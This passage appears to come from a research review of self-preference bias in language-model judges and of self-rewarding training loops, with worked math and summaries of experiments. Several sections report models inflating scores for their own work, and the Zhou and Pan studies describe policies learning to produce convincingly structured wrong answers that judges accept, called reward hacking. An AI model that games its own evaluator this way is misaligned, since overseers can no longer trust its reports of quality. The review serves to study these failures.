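| Another model of the same family writes the answer | Judge favors it if the wording is predictable | Judge accepts the mistakes that it would also make |
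| An unrelated judge makes the same mistakes as the author | No preference if the wording is unfamiliar | Judge accepts those mistakes anyway |

The style experiment only partly tested rewording. The reduction in self-preference is evidence that shared error is not the whole cause, unless rewriting also corrected mistakes or evened out quality. To separate familiarity from recognition, an experimenter would have to make a judge's own text less predictable but still recognizable, or less recognizable but still predictable.

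*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) provides the best test of the family prediction. Judges from the Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5 families compared answers from all four families, but none saw its own text. To control for quality, the researchers compared different judges' support for the same family's answers. For example, Yi answers received 49.7% support from the Yi judge and an average of 42.1% from the others. The Yi judge therefore favored its own family's answers by 7.6 points, even though it preferred them slightly less than half the time. The average effect over the four families was 6.7 points.

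Text from the judge's own family was also more predictable, with a typical perplexity of about 2, compared with about 4 for text from other families. When Awuni and colleagues controlled for this difference in their regression, the family effect fell by 61%, from an increase of about 35% in the odds of support to about 12%, but remained statistically significant. They describe this as an association and don't claim that predictability caused the preference. Shared mistakes could also explain part of the effect, since related models tend to make similar errors as well as use similar wording.

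The answer-key results support shared error as an explanation for unrelated judges, because models accepted wrong answers from other developers' models when they had made the same mistakes. Judges that read the answers also share some errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) reports an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten judges. But neither experiment matched an unrelated judge to an author by their mistakes while also measuring how familiar the text was to the judge.

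Shared error can't be the only cause of self-preference, because some large judges in the swap experiments by Roytburg and colleagues still favored their own answers over other models' answers that reached the same wrong conclusion. The judge's answer and the other model's answer could still differ in wording and reasoning, so either familiarity or recognition could explain the remaining preference.

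If familiarity or shared error explains self-preference, naming the model that wrote each answer should also make little difference. When Ansari and colleagues revealed which model had written each medical answer, self-preference fell slightly, by about 8%. This fits both explanations, but the judges might also have recognized their own answers without the names. Labels did change the scores in the experiment with story elements, so a judge that favors familiar text may still respond to stated authorship.

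## How could the bias grow when a model is trained on its own scores?

Self-preference bias may have no effect on training when the model writes all the candidate answers itself. Suppose three answers deserve scores of 7, 6 and 5, and the model adds a point to each because it wrote them. The scores become 8, 7 and 6, but the order stays the same, so a loop like the one Yuan and colleagues built will train on the same pair of answers as it would without the bias.

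Some methods that use the scores themselves also remove a bonus that is the same for every answer. GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a common form of reinforcement learning, subtracts the group's average from each score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Both sets of scores then become 1.22, 0 and −1.22. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same cancellation in a proof, where any part of the reward that depends only on the prompt drops out of the comparison between two answers to that prompt.

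A pass mark changes the result. If an answer needs a 7 to pass, one answer passes with the fair scores and two pass with the inflated scores. With a reward of 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, GRPO would change the second answer's value from −0.71 to +0.71, so training would encourage an answer that it should discourage. With a bonus of two points, all three answers would pass, and the model would learn nothing from the question. An equal bonus also matters if some candidates come from other authors, because it can raise the model's own answer above a better one.

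Otherwise, the bias can affect training only if the judge overrates some of the model's answers more than others. Familiarity could cause this, since the judge would overrate the most predictable answers the most. Shared error could also cause it, if the judge accepts the mistakes that the model makes most often. Recognition would have this effect only if the judge recognized some of the model's answers more readily than others.

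### When the reward is the model's own confidence

In the simplest case, the judge scores an answer by the logarithm of the probability that the model gives it. Among answers of equal length, this ranks the one with the lowest perplexity first, so the judge rewards familiarity and nothing else. Training then looks for the model π that maximizes

$$E_{y \sim \pi}\left(\log \pi_t(y \mid x)\right) - \beta\, \text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_t)$$

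Here π_t is the model at round t. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new model's probabilities have moved from the old ones, and β sets the penalty for moving. For any reward r, the solution is to multiply each answer's old probability by exp(r/β) and rescale the results so that they add up to 1. With r = log π_t, this gives

$$\pi_{t+1}(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_t(y \mid x)\, e^{\log \pi_t(y \mid x)/\beta} \;=\; \pi_t(y \mid x)^{1+1/\beta}$$

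*Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2024) derives this form for a single round. It calls the general process sharpening, because the process concentrates probability on the answers the model already favors.

Suppose β is 1 and a model gives one answer a probability of 0.60 and the only alternative 0.40. Squaring these probabilities gives 0.36 and 0.16, and rescaling gives the first answer 0.36/0.52 = 0.69. Two more rounds raise it to 0.84 and then 0.96. The formula contains no term for correctness, so this happens whether the first answer is right or wrong.

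The change speeds up because the judge changes along with the policy. Each round squares the odds in favor of the first answer, so they rise from 1.5 to 2.25, 5.1 and 25.6. A frozen judge that kept using the first model's probabilities would instead multiply the odds by 1.5 each round, and the answer's probability would reach only 0.84 after three rounds. A larger penalty slows the change. The first round would raise the probability from 0.60 to 0.61 with β at 10, but to 0.99 with β at 0.1.

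### When familiarity competes with quality

An actual LLM judge also responds to quality. To include this, let the judge's score be q(y) + λ log π_t(y), where q is its estimate of quality and λ is the weight it puts on familiarity. Take one wrong and one right answer. Let L be the logarithm of the odds in favor of the wrong answer, and d the right answer's lead in estimated quality. The same solution as before gives

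$$L_{t+1} = L_t + \frac{\lambda L_t - d}{\beta}$$

The term λL_t is the wrong answer's extra bonus for familiarity. The wrong answer becomes less likely if this bonus is smaller than d and more likely if it is larger. As the answer becomes more likely, it also becomes more familiar, which increases its bonus in the next round. The judge's bias toward that answer therefore grows even though λ stays the same.

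Suppose the wrong answer starts with a probability of 0.60, and λ and β are both 1. If d is 0.5, that probability falls to 0.58, 0.53 and 0.44 over three rounds. If d is 0.3, it rises to 0.63, 0.67 and 0.76. A small difference in how well the judge estimates quality can therefore reverse the outcome. This calculation keeps d fixed, but in a real loop training could make the judge better or worse at estimating quality.

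### What the 2026 guarantees prove

Fu and colleagues analyzed the pure confidence reward over many rounds. In their setting, the model samples n pairs of answers per round, scores them by log-probability and trains on the difference in score, for T rounds. Their main theorem limits the share of prompts on which the final model gives its own most likely answer a probability of 1 − δ or less. With high probability,

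$$\text{share} \;\lesssim\; \frac{A+B}{\gamma\delta\sqrt{n}}, \qquad A = \sqrt{\frac{1}{c}}, \qquad B = \sqrt{\frac{\kappa_0}{(1+\sqrt{nc})^{T-1}}}$$

- c is the lowest probability that the model gives its own top answer, on any prompt and in any round.
- γ is the smallest gap in log-probability between the top answer and the runner-up, again over all prompts and rounds.
- κ₀ is the average of 1 divided by the starting model's probability for its top answer, so it is large when the starting model is unsure.
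- The symbol ≲ leaves out constant and logarithmic factors.

The term B shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds. Fu and colleagues conclude that repeated self-rewarding overcomes a poor starting model, and they say this is why the method works.

However, the theorem covers only the model's confidence in its own top answer, not whether that answer is correct. With δ at 0.05, the model that ended at 0.96 in the earlier example counts as a success even if its answer is wrong.

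The conclusion about poor starting models is also weaker than it seems. The theorem assumes that c and γ are positive in every round, including the start. Since c is also a lower limit on the starting model's confidence, κ₀ can't exceed 1/c. B is therefore never larger than A, and extra rounds can at most halve the bound.

The constant c can be tiny for long answers. If a model gives each of the 200 tokens in its most likely answer a probability of 0.9, the whole answer has a probability of about 7 in 10 billion. The bound would then be uninformative unless n were above a billion, but Yuan and colleagues trained on a few thousand pairs per round. The theorem also assumes that the model can represent each round's ideal solution exactly, and it doesn't cover the written 0-to-5 grades that Yuan and colleagues used.

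### When sharpening helps

Sharpening can make the model give its best answer more reliably, but it can't add information the model lacks. It raises accuracy when the model's most likely answers are usually right.

Suppose a model faces 100 questions, and on each it gives one answer a probability of 0.60 and another 0.40. If the likelier answer is right on 70 questions, accuracy starts at 54% and approaches 70% as the likelier answers' probabilities rise toward 1. The model also becomes almost certain of 30 wrong answers. If the likelier answer is right on only 40 questions, accuracy falls from 48% toward 40%.

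Huang and colleagues found evidence that a model's own scores can help it select better answers. On a set of competition mathematics problems, correct answers from Phi-3.5-Mini, a small open model, tended to have higher log-probability than its incorrect ones. In tests on seven models and six tasks, sampling 50 answers and keeping the most likely one often beat greedy decoding, which picks the most likely token at each step. The model must already assign its best answer a reasonable probability, because an answer with a probability of 0.01 takes about 100 samples on average to appear once.

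He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, tested how long such gains last. They used rewards based either on the model's certainty or on a majority vote, which gives 1 to each sampled answer that matches the most common one and 0 to the rest. They proved that training on the majority vote concentrates all probability on the initial majority answer, as long as the majority never changes and every update strengthens it. The first condition assumes much of the conclusion, so the experiments are more informative than the proof.

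Researchers trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small open model, on about 17,000 mathematics problems. On three tests, training with majority voting initially matched or beat training with the correct answers. Later, the reward from voting kept rising while accuracy fell. They varied four training settings across five kinds of reward, and nearly every version eventually declined. The most stable version lasted about 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes through the data.

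He and colleagues also trained the model on 25 single problems, one at a time, with a certainty reward. In 22 cases, training only strengthened the model's initial tendency, right or wrong. Two answers changed from wrong to right, and one changed from right to wrong.

Strengthening a mistake on one problem didn't always lower accuracy on others. When the researchers trained the model on each of six problems where the highest-rewarded answer was mostly wrong, it learned to solve two other problems it had previously failed. But those two had also changed from wrong to right in the earlier test, so choosing them favored this result. The study didn't include loops in which an LLM judge grades open-ended answers, so its results apply to those loops only by analogy.

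### Three measures of a biased reward

Tan, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop*, a paper from the machine learning conference ICML, separated three ways in which a model's rewards for itself can go wrong. The first is reward noise, the average distance between the reward r_i that answer i receives and the correct reward r*_i, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The second is coupling, which measures how closely the reward follows the score r̃_i that the policy would give on its own. For a group of G answers,

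$$\text{noise} = \frac{1}{G}\sum_i |r_i - r^*_i| \qquad\qquad \text{coupling} = 1 - \frac{1}{G}\sum_i |r_i - \tilde r_i|$$

The third is skew, which shows whether errors mostly over-reward wrong answers or under-reward right ones:

$$\text{skew} = \frac{\text{total under-reward}}{\text{total over-reward}} - \frac{p}{1-p}$$

Here p is the share of correct answers. The last fraction is the ratio expected if errors were equally common on right and wrong answers. A negative skew means that the rewards lean toward being too high.

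Suppose a model answers two questions ten times each and rewards the answers that match the majority. On the first question, eight answers are right and two are wrong, so it rewards the eight right answers. On the second, six answers make the same mistake, three are right and one makes a different mistake, so it rewards the six that share a mistake.

- The noise is 9/20 = 0.45, from six wrong answers with a reward and three right answers without one.
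- The coupling is 1, because the vote is the policy's own.
- The skew is 3/6 − 11/9 = −0.72, which indicates over-reward.

Under a softer rule, each answer's reward is the share of answers that agree with it. On the second question, the six wrong answers get 0.6 each and the three right ones get 0.3 each, so the noise falls from 0.9 to 0.58. On the first question, the noise rises from 0 to 0.2 because the right answers no longer get full reward. The softer rule therefore reduces the damage when the majority is wrong but adds some noise when the majority is right. The coupling is still 1.

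### Why over-reward does more harm

To study these factors separately, Tan and colleagues created 375,000 arithmetic problems and trained Qwen2.5 1.5B on them. They started with correct rewards, then added random errors to control the noise, uneven errors to control the skew, and errors linked to the model's current predictions to control the coupling.

More reward noise slowed learning and lowered final accuracy, and beyond a certain level training collapsed. At a constant noise level, final accuracy rose when the researchers shifted the errors from over-reward toward under-reward. Under-reward weakens the push toward correct answers, whereas over-reward adds a push toward wrong ones. Errors that followed the policy's predictions did much more damage than errors independent of them at the same noise level. This coupling strengthened learning when the majority answer was right and strengthened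 the mistake when it was wrong.

The researchers then took an ordinary majority-vote loop on the same problems and corrected some of its rewards during training:

| Rewards corrected | Final accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 57.6% |
| 10% of over-rewards | 66.6% |
| 30% of over-rewards | 75.4% |
| 50% of over-rewards | 83.1% |
| All over-rewards | 96.0% |
| All under-rewards | 74.8% |

Correcting half of the over-rewards helped more than correcting every under-reward. This comparison exaggerates the difference, though. When the majority answer is wrong, it has at least as many votes as the right answer, so there are at least as many over-rewards as under-rewards to correct. The experiment with constant noise is better evidence that over-reward does more harm per error.

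The model reached 96.0% accuracy on this task even though the under-rewards remained. Once every over-reward is gone, no answer to a question earns a reward if the model's most common answer is wrong, so GRPO has nothing to reinforce. The model therefore learned only from questions where its most common answer was already right.

An LLM judge that accepts a wrong answer over-rewards it, so a judge with a higher false-positive rate on its own outputs makes the kind of error that did the most damage in these experiments. They used small models and arithmetic, so the effect could be much larger or smaller for a large model that grades essays.

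### Less coupling does not guarantee better training

Tan and colleagues also tested rewards from an LLM judge. These were less coupled to the policy overall than majority-vote rewards, which makes sense because a judge that reads an answer can give the policy's most common choice a low score. But the coupling could remain high on wrong answers.

The lower coupling didn't produce better models. Judge rewards led to lower average accuracy than majority voting in all five combinations of model and training data, with models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. They improved on the untrained model in three of the five and made it worse in the other two, both with competition mathematics. These are the results for Qwen2.5-Math 7B, averaged over six mathematics tests with eight attempts per problem:

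| Source of the reward | Average accuracy | At least one of eight attempts correct |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 25.7% | 54.8% |
| Answer key | 38.9% | 55.5% |
| LLM judge | 13.4% | 22.5% |
| Majority vote | 33.0% | 47.1% |
| Share of answers that agree | 27.1% | 31.6% |
| Model's certainty (Intuitor) | 33.7% | 48.3% |
| Votes across reworded questions (Co-rewarding) | 35.3% | 51.2% |
| Ensemble | 37.5% | 52.8% |

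After training with majority voting, the model got more individual attempts right but solved fewer problems at least once in eight attempts, as expected from sharpening. It became more consistent partly by no longer producing some answers that were sometimes correct. Training with the LLM judge lowered both figures, so sharpening toward the model's existing answers doesn't fully explain the judge's failure here.

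### Pooling the votes of several copies

The ensemble in the last row is the remedy that Tan and colleagues propose. It replaces one model's vote with a vote among several copies trained on different parts of the data:

1. Two copies of the same model each write eight answers to a question, and the method pools all sixteen.
2. Each answer gets a mixture of two rewards. One is 1 for the majority answer and 0 for the rest, and the other is the share of the pool that agrees. The majority vote counts for more when the copies are confident in the result.
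3. The method selects fewer majority answers for training when that confidence is low, and keeps more of the alternatives.
4. After training, the researchers merge the copies into a single model.

Suppose the first copy gives a wrong answer six times and the right one twice, while the second copy gives the same wrong answer three times and the right one five times. The wrong answer wins the pooled vote by nine to seven. If the two rewards have equal weight, each wrong answer gets 0.78 and each right one gets 0.22. Under the first copy's own vote, each wrong answer would have received 1 and each right one 0. In this case, pooling reduces the wrong answer's advantage but doesn't correct the mistake.

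The ensemble averaged 37.5% accuracy, compared with 35.3% for the best self-rewarding baseline, Co-rewarding, a gain of 2.2 percentage points, or 6.2% in relative terms. It came within a relative 3.6% of the accuracy reached by training with the answer key. It kept the coupling close to 1 when the majority answer was right and reduced it when the majority was wrong.

The remaining gap was much larger on the arithmetic problems. With four copies, the ensemble reached 71.5% accuracy, compared with 60.4% for the best self-rewarding baseline and 93.2% for the answer key. Most of the improvement over ordinary majority voting came from pooling the votes, which raised accuracy from 57.4% to 67.6%. The mixed rewards and selection added the rest.

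Pooling helps only when the copies make different mistakes, and these copies began with identical weights. In the competition mathematics runs, the pooled vote's lead over the average copy peaked at 4.9 percentage points partway through training, then fell to 2.1 by the end. The result doesn't show how well a panel of LLM judges would work, because the copies vote with their own answers, whereas judges grade answers they are given.

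## What have experiments over several rounds found?

The first experiments used self-refinement, in which a model revises its own text without training. Researchers compared the model's scores with an outside measure of quality. Later experiments trained the model after each round. None of these experiments tracked how the judge scored its own text and other authors' text from round to round, so they give better evidence of overrating than of self-preference.

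### Ten rounds of self-refinement

In *Pride and Prejudice*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) had six models, including GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Gemini and Llama 2 7B, refine their own work. The tasks were mathematics, translation into English from four less common languages, and writing a text that contained about 30 given words. In each round, the model listed the faults in its latest version and wrote a new one. The new version replaced the old one only if the model scored it higher.

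They used two statistics. With x_i as the model's score for text i minus the true score,

$$\text{bias} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i x_i \qquad\qquad \text{skewness} = 1 - \frac{D}{S}$$

Here D is the sum of |x_i − x_j| over all ordered pairs of texts, including each text paired with itself, and S is the sum of |x_i + x_j| over the same pairs.

The second statistic, distance skewness, detects lopsided errors that the average can hide. If a model overrates one text by 3 points and underrates three others by 1 point each, its bias is zero, but its skewness is 1 − 24/36 = 0.33. Skewness is 0 when the errors are symmetric around zero and 1 when they are all the same nonzero number. Skewness doesn't show whether the model rates too high or too low.

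Translations were scored from −25 to 0, where 0 means no errors. One Yoruba sentence was about mice that used to be diabetic and no longer are. GPT-4's translation reversed the meaning, and both GPT-4 and a human grader gave it −11. After two revisions, the translation read "Presently, we have four non-diabetic rats that have developed diabetes". The human grader still gave it −11, but GPT-4 gave it 0.

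A graduate student graded samples of the Yoruba translations from before the first round and after the tenth:

| Model | Bias before | Bias after | Skewness before | Skewness after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 8.06 | 14.6 | 0.452 | 0.692 |
| GPT-3.5 | 19.6 | 21.9 | 0.803 | 0.885 |
| Gemini | 9.62 | 17.6 | 0.455 | 0.766 |

The human scores showed no measurable improvement in the translations. GPT-3.5's bias grew least, but it was already close to the maximum of 25. GPT-3.5 did improve at writing texts that included a given set of words. It included every word in about 2% of its first texts and about 20% by the fifth round, but its estimate of its own progress rose faster.

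The rule for accepting revisions can increase bias by itself. Suppose a judge's scores are right on average but have random errors with a standard deviation of 3 points. If it scores 32 equally good translations, the highest score will be about 6 points too high, because picking the top score favors errors that raise the score. Xu and colleagues ran a similar test in which three open models each chose the best of several translations they had written. As the number of candidates rose from 1 to 32, the bias of the chosen translation increased from 8.75 to 20.9 for Llama 2 7B, from 12.4 to 18.5 for Mixtral and from 14.8 to 18.5 for DeepSeek's model. The models themselves did not change, so the increase came from selecting translations by a noisy or biased score.

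Xu and colleagues' bias statistic also lacks the comparison with other authors that the definition of self-preference requires. Their closest test to such a comparison used 100 translations by another system. GPT-4 and Gemini underrated these translations at first, but their bias rose after they paraphrased them. Xu and colleagues attribute the rise mainly to paraphrasing that lowered the quality of the translations but that the models rated as an improvement.

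The models could correct their errors when they received accurate feedback. When a separate program with access to the reference translation marked the location, type and severity of each error, the translations improved from round to round. The score for GPT-4's sentence about the mice rose from −11 to −1. Model size also affected the bias, which leveled off after the fifth round in Llama 2 70B but grew in the 7B and 13B versions.

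### Essays and the shared conversation

*Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) separated the effect of the conversation from the effect of the model. The experiment started with 23 human-written college application essays. GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 played both judge and author. In each of five rounds, the judge gave advice and a score from 1 to 10, and the author rewrote the essay. Three people then graded each version without seeing the others.

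GPT-3.5 and the human graders gave the original essays similar scores. Over the rounds, GPT-3.5's scores rose well above the human scores, which fell in the last round. Both sets of scores kept rising only for grammar and punctuation. For depth, detail and style, the human scores stopped rising after the first revision or later fell. GPT-4 also gave inflated scores, but the human scores for its essays were rising by the end.

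Pan and colleagues then had GPT-3.5 grade the same essays without the conversation, and its scores stayed close to the human ones. The inflation therefore depended on the conversation being in GPT-3.5's context, since having written the essays wasn't enough to cause it.

Pan and colleagues also varied how many earlier rounds the judge and author could see. Scores diverged from the human ones when both saw one round, and diverged more when both saw three. When one saw a single round and the other saw three, the difference was no longer statistically significant, though a test with only 23 essays could easily miss a small effect. Pan and colleagues suggest that a shared history leads both roles to misread the rubric in the same way, but they didn't test this directly. The revision test on IFEval, which found no detectable effect of the author's conversation, involved a single edit to fix a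 clearly defined fault, so a shared misreading was less likely.

### Three rounds of self-rewarding training

The self-rewarding loop by Yuan and colleagues added training, with encouraging results. When GPT-4 compared answers to 256 prompts, the model's second version beat the first on 55.5% of them and lost on 11.7%. The third version beat the second on 47.7% and lost on 12.5%. The researchers also compared answers to 50 prompts themselves, without knowing which version had written them, and later versions showed a larger advantage over a baseline.

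The model's agreement with human rankings of answer pairs also rose, from 78.7% for M1 to 80.4% and then 81.7%. Most of the total improvement came from the earlier training on graded examples, which had raised agreement from 65.1% to 78.7%.

These figures provide little evidence about self-preference, because people wrote the answers in the judging test. A judge can get better at ranking human answers while increasingly overrating its own. To detect that, Yuan and colleagues would have needed human grades for both the model's answers and other models' answers after each round.

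The average length of the answers also rose from 1,092 for M1 to 2,552 for M3 (the paper gives no unit, but these are characters or tokens). Yuan and colleagues note that longer answers tend to be rated higher, so length may explain part of the gain. Scores on some standard tests fell slightly between M1 and M3, for example from 57.5 to 53.1 on a set of science questions. Yuan and colleagues called their results preliminary and left open whether the model could learn to exploit its own judging.

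The judge also improved in a newer loop, *J-Zero* (2026), which trains the judge along with the model whose answers it scores. The judge's average accuracy on RM-Bench, a fixed set of answer pairs, rose from 92.61% to 93.95%. The gain was largest on hard pairs (85.08% to 89.85%), which test whether a judge prefers polished but flawed answers. Training a judge inside a loop therefore doesn't necessarily make it worse, although a fixed benchmark again can't show how the judge scores the loop's own answers.

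Better judging may not be enough for improvement either. *S3Gym* (2026) compared the scores that models gave their own actions with the rewards from the environments they acted in. The scores were only partly reliable, and closer agreement with the rewards wasn't associated with greater improvement (correlation of −0.23).

### Training on verdicts about school mathematics

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, tested a same-model loop on questions with known answers. The main experiment used Qwen3 4B and GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. One iteration of the loop worked as follows:

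1. The model wrote four answers to each of 128 training questions. It had to return only a final answer and a short explanation, with its longer reasoning mode turned off.
2. The same model scored each answer from 0 to 1 without a reference solution, and accepted those with at least 0.5.
3. An accepted answer and a rejected answer to the same question formed a preference pair.
4. The model trained on these pairs with DPO.

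Zhou then tested the model on 1,319 separate questions by comparing its final answers with the correct ones. Zhou never showed the correct answers to the judge or used them in training. This check makes it possible to measure the judge–truth gap, which is the share of answers the judge accepts minus the share that are correct.

Over three training runs, the share of answers the judge accepted rose from 71.6% to an average of 93.8%, while the share that were correct went from 20.9% to 20.2%. The gap between the two widened from about 51 percentage points to 73.5, so much of it was there before training.

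Zhou also ran the loop for five iterations with three random seeds, checking 128 questions each time. The pass rate rose early to around 90% and stayed there, while accuracy showed no clear change.

The way the loop forms pairs may help explain this. A question is useful for training only if the judge accepts at least one answer and rejects at least one. If the four verdicts on each question were independent, raising the pass rate from 72% to 90% would cut the share of usable questions from 73% to 34%, leaving less training data.

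### The gap and its ceiling

The gap depends on how often the model is wrong and how often the judge notices. Let EM be accuracy by exact match with the correct answer, FPR the false-positive rate, and FNR the share of correct answers that the judge rejects. The judge accepts most correct answers and some wrong ones, so its pass rate is

$$p = \text{EM}\,(1-\text{FNR}) + (1-\text{EM})\,\text{FPR}$$

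Subtracting EM gives the gap:

$$p - \text{EM} = (1-\text{EM})\cdot\text{FPR} - \text{EM}\cdot\text{FNR}$$

The first product is the share of answers that are wrong but accepted by the judge, and the second is the share that are correct but rejected. Out of every 1,000 answers from the untrained model, 209 were correct. The judge accepted 65.1% of the 791 wrong ones, or about 515, and rejected 3.6% of the correct ones, or about 8. The gap is (515 − 8)/1,000, or 50.7 points.

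Since FPR can't exceed 1 and FNR can't be negative, the gap can't exceed 1 − EM. A model that is right 20% of the time can have a gap of up to 80 points, while one that is right 90% of the time can have a gap of at most 10. Zhou calls this limit falsifiable, but it follows from the fact that no pass rate can exceed 100%. The version that could fail uses the accuracy before training as a limit on the gap after training, because training might make the model less accurate. It held in all four of these settings:

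| Setting | Accuracy before training | Ceiling (points) | Gap after training (points) | Wrong answers accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, short answers | 20.9% | 79.1 | 73.5 | 90.6% |
| Qwen3 8B, short answers | 32.0% | 68.0 | 62.0 | 93.0% |
| Qwen3 4B, with reasoning | 83.6% | 16.4 | 8.6 | 54.0% |
| Qwen3 4B, factual questions | 89.3% | 10.7 | −4.1 | Not reported |

### Did the judge change, or the answers?

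Zhou tested whether the rise in the judge's pass rate was a side effect of DPO, unrelated to the judge's verdicts. When the verdicts were the reward, the pass rate rose by 14 points and accuracy stayed flat. A control run used the same algorithm and data but rewarded correct answers instead. Its pass rate showed no significant change, and its accuracy rose by about 3 points. The inflation therefore came from training on the verdicts.

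When one model both generates and judges answers, training might also make the judge more lenient, which would raise the pass rate even if the answers were no more convincing. Zhou therefore had the original, untrained model judge wrong answers from before and after training, so any change in its false-positive rate had to come from the answers. That rate rose from 65% to 89% for the 4B model, from 44% to 93% for the 8B model and from 60% to 89% for the 14B model.

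The number of wrong answers barely changed, so a change in how often the model failed doesn't explain the result. Added length is also ruled out, because the wrong answers that the judge accepted were shorter on average after training. Zhou describes these answers as cleanly structured solutions with faulty arithmetic.

A policy can learn to exploit a frozen judge's weaknesses, even though the judge itself can't drift. *When Models Judge Themselves* (2026) reports a similar problem in training models to reason about images. The judge was a frozen copy of the starting policy. Using its raw scores as the reward amplified its errors and made the policy settle too early on what the judge preferred. The paper's recommended method uses the scores only to adjust another reward, within set limits.

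### How much depends on turning reasoning off

Zhou deliberately suppressed reasoning so that the model would give enough wrong answers for the loop to exploit. Qwen3 4B solves 93% of the same test problems when it can reason first, so an accuracy of 20% reflects the answer format more than the difficulty of the questions. With reasoning on, the gap after training was only 8.6 to 12.5 points.

With reasoning on, the judge was still unreliable after training and accepted 54% of wrong answers. The gap was smaller because there were far fewer wrong answers to accept. It could be large again for a model working on problems that are hard for it even with reasoning.

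Zhou found some evidence for this in programming, without any training. Qwen3 1.7B wrote 16 solutions to each of 120 recent problems with its reasoning mode on, then judged them. The gap between the judge's acceptance rate and the pass rate on hidden tests was 20 points when one solution was chosen at random, and 58.8 points when the solution the judge rated highest of the 16 was chosen. The pass rate itself hardly changed (27% to 29%). As with the translations, selecting on any imperfect score would produce some of the increase in the gap.

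Larger models in the same range were not clearly safer. With short answers, the gap after training was 63.5 points for Qwen3 1.7B, 62.0 for 8B and 53.1 for 14B. All three are far smaller than the models that big developers train on their own verdicts.

### Five runs with Gemma

Zhou repeated the experiment with Gemma 3 12B as both policy and judge, using five random seeds and 256 test questions. The results varied much more:

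| Run | Judge pass rate before and after | Accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65.2% → 81.3% | 24.2% → 23.4% |
| 2 | 65.6% → 86.3% | 24.2% → 23.4% |
| 3 | 65.2% → 59.8% | 24.2% → 23.0% |
| 4 | 65.2% → 81.6% | 24.2% → 25.4% |
| 5 | 65.2% → 64.1% | 24.2% → 24.2% |

Across five runs that differed only in seed, the pass rate rose sharply in three and didn't rise in the other two. In those three runs, the false-positive rate rose from 54% to between 75% and 82%. A single run is therefore weak evidence of whether such a loop inflates the pass rate.

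Unlike in the Qwen runs, answers in the inflated Gemma runs became longer, and the share that hit the length limit rose from 14% to between 40% and 44%. Cut-off answers may be harder for the judge to fault, so Gemma may have raised its pass rate in a different way from Qwen. Llama 3.1 8B, which initially accepted only 13% of its own wrong answers, showed a weaker form of the effect.

All these results, including the replications, come from a single-author preprint. The training experiments tested only small models, mostly on school mathematics, with just 128 questions per iteration.

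### Self-preference or plain judge error?

Zhou's measurements show that the judge overrates its own answers, but this alone doesn't establish self-preference bias. If Qwen3 4B before training accepted 65% of its own wrong answers and 65% of another model's wrong answers, it would have a large judge–truth gap but no self-preference.

Other evidence from the same paper suggests that ordinary judge error is the main cause. Judges from other developers also accepted more of the wrong answers after training, and the Qwen judge rejected nearly all of them when it had to solve the problem first. The model seems to have learned to write errors that are hard for any judge to notice without doing the arithmetic.

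Self-preference could still have contributed. A judge that shares the author's mistakes or finds its wording familiar would start with a higher false-positive rate on its own work, so the loop would reward more wrong answers. An experimenter could measure this by giving the judge other models' wrong answers to the same questions before and after each round, as Roytburg and colleagues did for judges outside a loop. If acceptance rose equally for all authors, the judge would have become more lenient in general. A larger rise for its own answers could mean growing self-preference, but those answers might also have become more convincing to everyone, which the experimenter would need to check by having unrelated models judge them.

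### Repeated fine-tuning without a judge

In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) found that a model's tendencies rarely grow when it trains on its own text. (An operation is idempotent if repeating it changes nothing further.) If they grew whenever it did so, loops would be dangerous even with a fair judge. The researchers gave models one of seven traits, including sycophancy, hopelessness, superstitious optimism and a mystical tone they called "bliss". Each model then generated training data for the next. GPT-4o-mini rated the trait's strength from 1 to 100, and the researchers counted a run as amplification if the rating rose at least 15 points above the first trained model's in the fourth cycle or later.

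In the main supervised setup, each cycle trained a fresh copy of the original model to imitate the answers of the previous cycle's model. The trait usually stayed level or faded. With enough data, the bliss trait persisted for 20 cycles without growing stronger. Training on free-form documents gave similar results, and the trait grew stronger in 12 of 270 runs.

This makes sense when nothing selects among the outputs. If a trait appears in 30% of a model's answers, it will appear in about 30% of a random sample of them, and a model that imitates the sample perfectly will show it at the same rate. Imperfect imitation can weaken the trait, and a small sample can push it up or down by chance. A judge changes this by selecting some answers over others, so the result doesn't contradict Zhou's.

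When supervised runs did amplify a trait, the effect was fragile. In one case, superstitious optimism grew when the first model had trained on 24 examples but nearly vanished when it had trained on 26. Roe and colleagues repeated such cases with new random seeds. Amplification recurred in 43 of the 170 runs that reused the first trained model, and 36 of those 43 involved hopelessness. It recurred in only 1 of the 170 runs that retrained the first model. Models with amplified traits also tended to break down, and one answered almost entirely in lucky emojis.

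Direct preference optimization (DPO) was the main exception. In each cycle, the preferred answers came from the latest model and the rejected ones from the original model, and training continued from the latest model's weights. Superstitious optimism and bliss grew reliably across many settings, misanthropy grew moderately, and harmful financial advice barely grew. The answers mostly remained coherent, although the sentences in the bliss example became very short.

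The amplification mostly disappeared when each DPO cycle restarted from the original model. For example, if one cycle added 10 points to a trait, three cycles that built on one another would add 30, but three that each restarted would add only 10. Some growth occurred in one restarted setup with a constant learning rate and a large dataset, but it stopped after the second cycle.

Roe and colleagues also trained a model continuously on its own documents, without preference pairs, and found no significant amplification, so continuing from the latest weights wasn't sufficient by itself. The cases with reliable amplification combined continued training with pairs that favored the newer model's answers over an older model's. Traits also grew when the rejected answers came from the model two cycles back instead of the original.

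The self-rewarding loop also used DPO and started each round from the previous version of the model. But both answers in each pair came from the same model, so a trait would grow only if the judge tended to choose answers that showed more of it. Answers grew longer from M1 to M3, which could be an example, although Yuan and colleagues didn't establish that the judge's preferences caused this.

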